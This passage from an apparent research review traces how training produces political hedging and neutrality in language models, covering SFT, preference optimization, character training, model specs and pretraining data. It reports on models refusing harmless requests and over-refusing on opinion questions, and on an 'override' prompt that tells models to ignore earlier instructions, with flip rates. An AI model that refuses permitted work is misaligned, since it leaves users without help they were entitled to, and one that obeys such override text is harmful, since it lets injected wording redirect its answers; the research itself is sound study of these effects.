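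Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model write an answer, then checked at each token what its base model would have written next, given the same text so far. In their main comparison, which used Llama 2, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens ranked lower than third. These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Remember" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

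"However" is one of the clearest single-word signs of hedging, so this result can support either side. The base model readily continues a hedged answer that has already been started, which suggests that it is able to hedge. But it was given the chat model's preceding words at every step, so the test doesn't show that it would have started a hedged answer itself. Suppose a 400-token answer contains 24 tokens (6%) that the base model ranks fourth or lower. Each can have a probability of at most 1/4, so the base model's chance of writing the whole answer is below (1/4)²⁴, or one in 280 trillion. Its chance of writing some hedged answer is far higher, because many other wordings would also count as hedged. The calculation only shows that two models can agree closely on most tokens and still write very different answers.

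A similar problem affects Lake and colleagues' claim that the chat model selects from the base model's useful behaviour. They found that what a chat answer leaves out tends to be unhelpful, so "selection" seems a fair description of what happens to the arguments. But it doesn't describe putting the case for and the case against into one reply, which is what turns two one-sided answers into a hedge.

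### Objections and recent work

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that alignment training also improves abilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples. Mistakes of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. A Llama 3 8B model trained on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths examples solved 46.5%. A GPT-4o judge still preferred the first model's answers 84% of the time, apparently because they sounded more like a chatbot's. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

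Their objection is weaker for hedging than for maths. If hedging is mainly a matter of style, their results suggest that about a hundred examples could teach it. Recognising which questions are contested and summarising each side fairly may take more examples.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is shallow. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which converts the final activation into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. The modified model reproduced all of the chat model's gains in safety, but on average only 58% of its gains in maths and 78% in truthfulness. It still solved more maths problems than the base model, so it wasn't scoring well on safety by refusing everything. The base model's activations must already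 have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well enough for a new last layer to use the difference.

That experiment would work well for studying hedging. If changing only the last layer made a base model hedge on abortion but not on geology, the information it needed to do so must already have been in the base model's activations. Chen and colleagues didn't measure balance in any of their benchmarks, but they found that changing the last layer could match the chat model closely for the first ten or so tokens and less closely after that. An opening such as "This is a complex issue" may therefore be shallow in their sense, while the survey of arguments that follows may depend on changes to earlier layers.

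They also found that training on a small set of examples can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Training Llama 2 7B on Zhou and colleagues' data raised its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%. This smaller model evidently learned to comply from the thousand mostly helpful examples, and the 13 rejections did too little to counter that.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defends a revised version of the hypothesis. It measures a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use the base model's weights without counting them toward its length, but any prompt, training data or new weights do count. On this view, adaptation is superficial if a short program is enough. With Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised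 the score on the same kind of maths problems to 72.2%. The unaided base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

This definition addresses Raghavendra and colleagues' point by making the target score explicit. A half-kilobyte program may be enough for a good score even if the best possible score takes a far longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to Chen and colleagues' focus on the last layer, because they got shorter programs and better scores with other methods. They found that post-training greatly shortens the program needed. Reaching a base model's best scores could take megabytes or gigabytes, whereas a chat model came close to its best with about a kilobyte. Part of this difference may be because the chat models had already trained on data for the same tasks.

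In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) rejects the cruder idea that fine-tuning is a removable filter over a neutral core. He argues that fine-tuning writes new patterns into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that pretraining was never neutral. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could accept both points, because a small amount of information can change many weights.

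A short program that makes a base model hedge, though, would be weak evidence that the model already tended to hedge. The instructions "If the question is contested, give both sides." and "If the question is contested, answer in rhyme." are both 46 characters long. If a base model could follow both, the hypothesis would count both habits as superficial, but that wouldn't show that base models already tend to answer contested questions in rhyme. A better test would compare how many examples or bits it takes to make each habit the default. If hedging needed far fewer than rhyming, that would be evidence that pretraining had already linked contested questions with balanced answers.

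## Training experiments that trace where neutrality appears

The reweighting formula describes an ideal result that real training may fall well short of. To see what each stage does in practice, researchers can train a base model themselves, save copies during training, and ask every copy the same contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts*. One of their models became much more neutral early in SFT when its example answers came from a mostly neutral chatbot, but hardly changed when they came from a less neutral one. Preference optimization then made it somewhat less neutral.

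### Measuring stance during training

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: the 3 and 8 billion parameter versions of Llama 3, and the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen 3. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions where necessary, and the researchers kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

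Each saved copy answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each label. For example, an answer might count as 0.10 support, 0.85 neutral and 0.05 oppose. The model's stance distribution is the average of these probabilities over the 250 answers on a topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on the judge.

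Two numbers describe how a stance changes during a stage of training:

drift magnitude = share at the end − share at the start

drift time = steps until the share is close to its peak or low point / total steps

If the neutral share rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift magnitude is 0.38. If the share gets close to its peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.10. "Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the most extreme value reached during that stage.

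The neutral label covers more than hedging. GPT-4o's instructions define it as taking neither side or avoiding a stance, which includes both balanced surveys and flat refusals. There was no label for irrelevant answers, so a base model's off-topic answers would probably also count as neutral.

### Two datasets with different effects

The researchers trained each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, with answers from GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, generated from 175 human-written examples. For preference optimization, they used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which pair a preferred answer with a rejected one.

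| Dataset | Stage | Stances in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | SFT | 72.3% neutral |
| Alpaca | SFT | 67% supportive |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimization | Little difference between most preferred and rejected answers |
| HH-RLHF | Preference optimization | Little difference between most preferred and rejected answers |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues report the same general pattern for the other models and topics. They attribute WildChat's effect to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse too often or stay neutral.

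The base Qwen 3 4B model's printed reply to a question about stopping immigration included "No, we should not close the gates" and praised what immigrants contribute. After SFT on Alpaca, the model's reply still rejected the idea. After SFT on WildChat, its reply began, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs", and then set out arguments from both sides.

An answer with a disclaimer can still take a side, though. When the WildChat version of Llama 3 8B was asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities, its answer also included a statement that it had no personal opinions, followed by an argument that schools have a responsibility to do so. Of the WildChat version's neutral answers, 62% were refusal-style and 38% were balanced, or about 45% and only 27% of all its answers. A reply like Qwen's could fit either description, so some of the refusal-style answers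 may also be hedging.

The change came early in training, but it may still have taken a lot of data. Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps, with three passes over 255,751 examples in batches of 128. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so a drift time of 0.09 probably refers to the first checkpoint, when the model had seen 64,000 examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that style mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples. Neutrality may have appeared just as quickly, but the WildChat checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

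### How neutral the models were before and after SFT

The appendix gives changes in the share of answers taking each stance, but these also limit what the shares themselves could be, because a share can't fall below zero. One later round of training reduced Llama 3 3B's neutral share on immigration by 0.51, so that share was at least 0.51 after SFT on WildChat. Other rounds reduced the supportive share by 0.06 and the opposing share by 0.03, which leaves at most 0.91 for neutral answers. SFT had added 0.38 to the neutral share, so the base model's neutral share was between 0.13 and 0.53.

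Even the bottom of this wide range is higher than the roughly 5% or less that base models scored in *Whose Side Are You On?*, where they chose from a list. Free text gives a base model more ways to avoid a position, including by failing to answer. The figures therefore don't conflict with Lake and colleagues' finding that the Llama 2 base model usually took a side.

The same reasoning shows that SFT left the models more neutral on some topics than others. After training on WildChat, Llama 3 3B was at least 86% neutral on abortion but at most about 57% neutral on climate change. For Qwen 3 4B, the limits were 88% and 57%. Both models probably learned this difference from GPT-3.5, which may have endorsed climate action more readily than abortion rights. However, the base models could also have started out more neutral on abortion, and the changes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation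 is right.

Alpaca is a useful control because it taught the models to follow instructions. If a base model already associated contested topics with balanced answers from an assistant, teaching it to act as an assistant might be enough to make it hedge. Yet Llama 3 3B became hardly more neutral on immigration after training on Alpaca. This counts against the strongest version of the amplification account, but not decisively, because most of Alpaca's answers on the contested topics were supportive and could have suppressed a tendency to hedge. A better control would remove every answer on a contested topic from the SFT data and then test the model on such questions.

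### Preference optimization on public datasets

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the models they had produced with SFT. The table shows how the neutral share changed when they trained the WildChat version of Llama 3 3B on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

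The paper describes the effect of preference optimization as "minimal to no value drift". The changes are smaller than the 0.38 from SFT, but all nine are decreases, averaging 0.13. On immigration, preference optimization reversed between a quarter and almost half of what SFT had added. "Minimal" seems to understate that, especially if the subject is hedging.

They argue that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar stances. They measured this with the distance between the two answers' stance distributions, which is 0 for two fully neutral answers and √2, or about 1.41, for a fully supportive answer and a fully opposing one. Most pairs were near the low end and often differed only in style or tone. If raters compare two balanced essays on immigration and choose the clearer one, the model learns about clarity and almost nothing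 about whether to take a side.

This explains why the changes were small, but not why neutrality fell every time. The cause may be that UltraFeedback's ratings depend partly on helpfulness and instruction following. A reply that starts with a disclaimer of any opinion doesn't do what the user asked, so such replies may have lost slightly more often than they won. That small difference could add up over 60,908 pairs. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by counting how often the neutral answer won in pairs with only one neutral answer.

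### Training on one-sided comparisons

To test whether the algorithms or the data were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers always disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen 2.5 72B write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. They made one version in which the supportive answer was always preferred and another in which the opposing answer was. The table gives the results for Llama 3 3B on immigration, again starting from the WildChat version.

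| Method | Preferred side | Change in support | Change in neutral | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Opposition | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Opposition | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Opposition | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

DPO could therefore undo most of the neutrality that SFT had produced. On abortion, it reduced the neutral share by about 0.85 whichever side it favoured, almost eliminating neutral answers, and training toward opposition worked slightly better than training toward support. These results don't fit well with the researchers' claim that DPO strongly reinforces stances the model already favours and only partly shifts it toward the others, though the immigration results loosely do.

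SimPO sometimes made the model more neutral, even though none of the preferred answers were meant to be neutral. When Qwen 3 4B was trained with SimPO to prefer opposition to gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, support fell by 0.23, neutrality rose by 0.23 and opposition didn't change. The training made supportive answers less likely, so the model gave more of the answers that were already common, which were neutral after its training on WildChat. A developer who only wanted to discourage one-sided answers could increase hedging the same way.

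Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed larger drifts. But the penalty weight *β* was already only 0.05. At that setting, an answer that gets 1 extra point of reward should become exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, times more likely relative to the alternatives. The penalty alone can't explain PPO's stability unless the reward model scored the two sides almost equally. It is more likely that PPO stopped far short of the ideal result.

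The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may be a simpler explanation. It was 0.00001 for DPO, twenty times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO. The researchers reasonably chose settings that earlier work had recommended for each method, but as a result the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms. Another table, in the appendix, shows PPO lowering support for abortion by 0.34, far more than in the WildChat runs, but a second appendix table lists identical drift magnitudes for a different setup, so at least one of the two is probably wrong.

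### The role of *β* in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller *β* in DPO leads to less drift because the model stays closer to the reference. This contradicts the usual interpretation, and it is the opposite of what they report for PPO. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises:

−log σ(*β*Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and Δ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer, compared with the reference. A smaller *β* means the model has to drift further to reduce the loss to a given level, because each level corresponds to a fixed value of *β*Δ. If that value is 2, then at a *β* of 0.5, Δ has to be 4, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one must rise about 55-fold. At a *β* of 0.1, Δ has to be 20, and the odds must rise about 485 million-fold.

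In a short training run, a smaller *β* could still change the model less. At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss changes with Δ at a rate of *β*/2, so a smaller *β* gives a smaller initial gradient. Optimizers such as Adam rescale their updates and cancel much of that difference. The statement may describe particular runs, but it doesn't show that a developer can preserve a model's hedging by lowering *β* in DPO.

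The experiment also was not designed to compare balanced answers with one-sided ones, which is the comparison that matters most for hedging. Both answers in every synthetic pair were supposed to take a side, so the experiment shows whether preference optimization can remove neutrality that a model already has. To find out whether it can create neutrality, researchers would have to pair a balanced answer with a one-sided one and mark the balanced answer as preferred. They could start from the Alpaca version, which was less inclined to give neutral answers.

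### Uneven mixtures of opinion

Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat left Llama 3 3B at least 86% neutral on abortion, although the dataset as a whole was 72.3% neutral. WildChat's answers on abortion may be more neutral than its average, or training may exaggerate whatever is most common in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation directly for political and religious opinions.

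The researchers used questions from US opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in each order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others.

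The main measure is the agreement score. A model that gives the Democratic majority's answer to 90 questions and the Republican majority's answer to 10 scores 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9. If only 70% of the training answers were Democratic, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

All five methods amplified the imbalance on questions whose meaning the training data covered. On other questions, the model's answers still moved toward the majority in the training data, but by less, and they changed little once the split passed about 70 to 30. Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models or mixed general tasks in with the opinions, but it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The methods that ended in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO provides little training signal when most of the sampled answers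 are the same.

Training amplifies a majority of Democratic answers, but whether it also amplifies a majority of hedged answers remains untested. If it does, a dataset in which 70% of the answers hedge could produce a model that hedges 90% of the time. The study measured which group a model agreed with, and every training answer chose an option. A score of 0.5 means that half of the matching answers are Democratic and half are Republican, so a model that takes a side every time can still score 0.5.

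The order of training also affected how easily later training could remove a preference. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then retrained each version on each of the eleven mixtures. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to 0.5. DPO on balanced data left most versions near where they started, and the extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. When the training included GRPO, some versions couldn't reach 0.5 with any mixture.

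This fits the limited effect of preference optimization on the WildChat models. It also suggests that a developer who wants a model to hedge less would probably do better to change the SFT examples than to add a few balanced comparisons at the end.

### Prompts that flip a learned preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to change the models' answers. Two of their five methods only added text to the prompt. An "endorsement" attributed the other group's answer to a source, and an "override" told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose that answer. The flip rate is the share of answers favouring the model's preferred group that switched to the other group's answer. The table covers versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained in two stages on party opinions.

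| Preference after first stage | Preference after final stage | Flipped by endorsement | Flipped by override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 21% | 58% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 9% | 39% |
| Neutral | Republican | 2% | 10% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 1% | 5% |
| Republican | Neutral | 4% | 7% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2% | 14% |
| Republican | Republican | 0% | 2% |

Models that ended up equally neutral responded very differently to an override. It flipped 58% of the answers if the model had been neutral from the start, but only 5% or 7% if the model had first learned a partisan preference. A model trained on an even mixture may be close to undecided on each question, so a small push is enough to change its answer. A model that first learned a side may instead be confident in each answer but favor different sides on different questions. Liu and colleagues don't establish this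 explanation, but the answer probabilities for each question would help to settle it.

The results were different when the researchers changed the models' weights. Scaling down the changes from the last training stage flipped 59% of answers in two-stage models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but none in models that had remained Republican. The first preference evidently remained, so undoing part of the later training could bring it back. Two chat models with the same hedging rate could therefore react differently to the same instruction because of how their developers trained them.

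### Gemini and Olmo

The experiments so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters and simple training recipes. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from a Google DeepMind interpretability team, examines commercial models. The team applied only SFT, using Gemini's own training data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the results with the production versions, which had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning.

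The two sets of models had very similar scores. The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The result surprised the team, who caution that it may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

None of these tests measured hedging. The closest measure is unnecessary refusal, since a model that is too cautious about harmless requests may also be too cautious about opinions. The result suggests that a large model can behave cautiously without reinforcement learning. However, Google DeepMind credits the combination of pretraining and SFT, and the update doesn't compare the pretrained models with the SFT versions, so it provides little evidence about whether SFT created the behaviour or amplified it.

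In research on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, preference optimization (DPO) had a larger effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, to rank the values the model expresses after each training stage. The rankings changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Safety-related values rose in the rankings during SFT and fell again during DPO.

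Sun, Conmy and Engels report the same rise and fall in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They also predicted the changes from the DPO data without training the model. They calculated the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers, then compared it with a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. Olmo's preference data therefore contained a consistent signal about values, and the weak signal in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF may not be typical of the data developers use.

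According to MATS, a research programme for AI safety, most of the value change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse. This resembles the fall in neutrality in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, since 62% of the neutral answers their models had learned from were refusal-style. In both cases, preference optimization may have mainly removed refusals, with little effect on answers that give a balanced overview of a debate.

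Zahraei and colleagues found the opposite trend in the larger OLMo 3 32B, which declined more survey questions after DPO and still more after reinforcement learning. The difference could come from model size or from the prompts. Many of the refusals in the 7B study concerned harmful requests, while the survey asked for opinions on social issues. Training can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests but less willing to give opinions.

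### Neutrality copied from another chatbot

WildChat shows how a base model can acquire neutrality, and SFT was the main cause in the new model. But the neutral answers it was trained on came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through alignment training. GPT-3.5 might have learned neutrality from human-written examples, raters' preferences or its pretraining data, and the experiment can't distinguish these because it starts with GPT-3.5's finished answers.

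Copying can even move a habit from one model's system prompt into another model's weights. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with an instruction to stay balanced, then uses its answers as SFT examples without including the instruction. The next model will learn to stay balanced without being told to, and removing its system prompt wouldn't reveal that the habit came from the first model's prompt. There is no evidence that this happened with WildChat.

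Training on an aligned model's answers doesn't always produce neutrality, either. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, yet its answers in Alpaca were mostly supportive. The two datasets differ in users, prompts and size as well as in the model that wrote the answers, so part of the contrast may come from what people asked. Researchers could remove that ambiguity by having both OpenAI models answer the same prompts and training a separate model on each set of answers.

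Developers may also find it hard to prevent such copying by removing political answers. Liu and colleagues had models with learned group preferences answer ordinary reasoning, knowledge and maths questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved toward their teachers' preferences in every combination tested, including on opinion questions that the teachers' own training hadn't covered. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* similarly reports that filtering out example outputs with an unwanted trait often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

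Neither study tracked hedging. If hedging spreads the same way, a model could learn to avoid taking sides on abortion from a chatbot's cautious answers about medicine or law. Bhatia and colleagues could test this with their existing materials by removing every conversation on their 11 topics from WildChat and repeating the SFT run.

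## What training data and developers' stated aims reward

Bhatia and colleagues could trace their models' neutrality to GPT-3.5's answers, but not to whatever had made GPT-3.5 neutral. Outsiders can't rerun a commercial model's training, but they can read what its developer claims to reward and, for a few open models, search the training data. The developers' statements are more informative about hedging because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they train for balance on contested topics, while studies of training data have mostly counted left-leaning and right-leaning text.

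### Anthropic's character training

Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a list of written character traits. It has published seven traits related to politics. One, which comes very close to defining hedging, is to inform users or "discuss different perspectives without expressing personal opinions or taking sides" on topics including abortion rights, gun control and immigration policy. Another is to answer in a way that wouldn't let anyone identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

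Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains the method. Claude writes messages that a user might send on a subject covered by a trait, such as "Should abortion be legal?" It then reads the traits, writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings, and this model presumably supplies the reward. In an interview reproduced in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Amanda Askell, who wrote traits for Claude, describes the process as a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. No human ranks the answers, but Anthropic's researchers choose the traits and check how each one changes Claude's behaviour.

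A one-sided "Yes" to the abortion question would rank low under the trait about not taking sides. A flat refusal should also rank low, because another trait is a willingness to discuss political issues. The hedged answer fits both traits, so character training should favour hedging over refusal. In contrast, most of the neutral answers from Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat models were refusal-style.

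The method also makes the distinction between alignment training and the system prompt less clear. Claude writes its candidate answers with the traits in its context, much as it would follow a system prompt, and training then makes similar answers more likely when the traits are absent. Even a model that seldom hedges will probably hedge when instructed to discuss several perspectives, which gives the preference model balanced answers to learn from.

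Anthropic's 2024 explanation seems to conflict with the trait about abortion. Anthropic considered training Claude to have no opinions on politics, but preferred to train models to be honest about their leanings, because a model that denies having opinions would seem more objective than it is. The two positions are compatible if Claude withholds an opinion without denying that it has one, and the trait says only that offering an opinion isn't Claude's place. By that standard, the disclaimers of any opinion that models learned from WildChat would be the wrong kind of hedge. Anthropic may also have changed its mind, since it says it regularly revises the traits and doesn't date them individually.

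### What the statement can prove

Anthropic has a commercial reason to advertise its even-handedness, but it is unlikely to have invented traits this specific. Its account is good evidence that it rewards hedging on named topics, but much weaker evidence of how much the reward changed Claude. To measure that change, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the political traits and compare the answers. Its posts don't report such a test.

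Anthropic's models probably began avoiding political opinions before the company introduced character training, which it first used on Claude 3. Claude Instant, an older model, often disclaimed any political preference in Rozado's tests, so something in Anthropic's earlier training or in the base model had already produced that behaviour. Character training may have replaced some of these disclaimers with balanced discussion.

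Anthropic's account is evidence that Claude's hedging doesn't come from the system prompt alone. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it uses character training to make Claude even-handed and then reinforces this through the system prompt, but it doesn't say how much each contributes.

Outsiders can now run a version of the missing test. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open implementation of character training with *Open Character Training* (2025), and noted that academics had hardly studied the method. Researchers could use the implementation to train one copy of an open model on Anthropic's abortion trait and another on the opposite trait, such as "I say which side of a controversy I find more convincing." If the model learned the balanced trait with much less training, that would suggest it already leaned toward hedging. Researchers would need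 to start from a base model, because a chat model may already have learned to hedge during alignment training.

### OpenAI's objectivity default

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. An early 2025 version includes the heading "Assume an objective point of view", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to help users explore several perspectives on topics with competing political or cultural viewpoints, not to give them a single answer.

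Objectivity is a default, so a user can still ask for a one-sided essay. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction should override this default, though a model can adapt its tone or style to the context. OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It admits that its models don't fully match the Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended or generalize in unexpected ways. It also deliberately leaves training recipes out of the Spec. The Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only indirect evidence of what it rewarded in any particular model.

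The Spec may also encourage caveats through its advice on mistakes. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). This advice is about errors rather than political disputes, but a model could learn from it to qualify its answers in general. Llama 3.1's hedged advice about cooking steak shows how broad such a habit can be, although that model was trained by Meta rather than OpenAI.

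OpenAI came closer to describing a reward in its 2025 work on political bias, where it said it wanted realistic questions to "test and train" its models. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five differently slanted versions for each topic, and reference answers to illustrate the Spec's idea of objectivity. GPT-5 then graded other answers on five axes, each a fault to be penalised: expressing personal opinions, covering only one side, refusing without justification, dismissing the user's political viewpoint, and amplifying it.

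If OpenAI used this score as a reward, it would push a model strongly toward hedging. A one-sided answer to an open question loses points for coverage, and for personal opinion if the model presents the view as its own. A refusal loses points too. A calm survey of the debate can score well on all five axes, none of which penalises an answer for having so many caveats that the user learns little.

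OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its previous models. It doesn't say whether it trained GPT-5 on these scores, so the improvement could have another cause. Expressing personal opinions remained one of the three most common forms of bias, which suggests that OpenAI could still reduce it through training. The company found little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, so how much a model hedges probably depends on how the user asks.

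### Political text in the training data

Developers' aims don't show what a base model learned in pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political text in the training data of three open models: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose these models because their pretraining data don't overlap. For OLMo 3, they could also examine the SFT and DPO data.

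The pretraining collections are too large to read in full, so the researchers drew random samples of about 200,000 documents, or 500,000 for OLMo 3's main collection. They left out code and maths datasets and removed non-English text. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
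|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, and by the widest margin in the SFT data. The left-leaning share of the SFT data is about two-fifths smaller than that of Dolma 3, while the right-leaning share is more than four-fifths smaller. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles when the researchers tested it on news stories that people had labelled.

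The label "neutral" covers everything else. An article that presents both sides of the abortion debate would get the same label as a cake recipe. Ceron and colleagues found that the neutral documents were largely non-political, but they didn't separate out those that were politically balanced. The label is also unreliable for political writing. About a third of the news stories classified as neutral had a political lean according to the human labels.

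### Whether models copy the data's stances

Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' opinions. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, such as a proposal for free childcare, grouped under eight policy issues. Each model answered 72 differently worded versions of every statement 30 times. For the data, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. With *S* supporting documents and *O* opposing ones, the score is:

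(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*)

The researchers then calculated the correlation between data and model across the eight issues.

| Model | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | DPO data | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 (not significant) |

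Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining establishes the match between data and stance, since the base model's correlation is already high. Stances in the SFT data are significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, so later training may still amplify the pattern.

Each of these correlations is based on only eight data points, and the 95% confidence interval for the one between OLMo 3 base and Dolmino 3 runs from 0.59 to 0.98. The four pretraining collections also correlate so closely with one another (0.96 on average) that OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon2's data nearly as well as its own. The researchers warn that the results don't establish that the data caused the models' stances.

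The score for the data is also a problem for studying hedging because it omits neutral documents. Sixty supporting documents and forty opposing ones give a score of 0.2, whether the data contains no neutral documents on the issue or ten thousand.

A correlation also doesn't measure the overall strength of the model's stances. Suppose a base model scores 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 on three issues, and its chat version hedges in four out of five answers on each. If each hedge counts as 0 and the other answers keep the same pattern, the scores shrink to 0.12, 0.04 and −0.08, but their correlation with the data stays the same. OLMo 3 could therefore have gone from never hedging to hedging most of the time without changing these results.

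### The Supreme Court study

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. They asked eight chat models to choose between two positions on each case, 30 times per case. They then searched pretraining collections for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the court's decision from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive).

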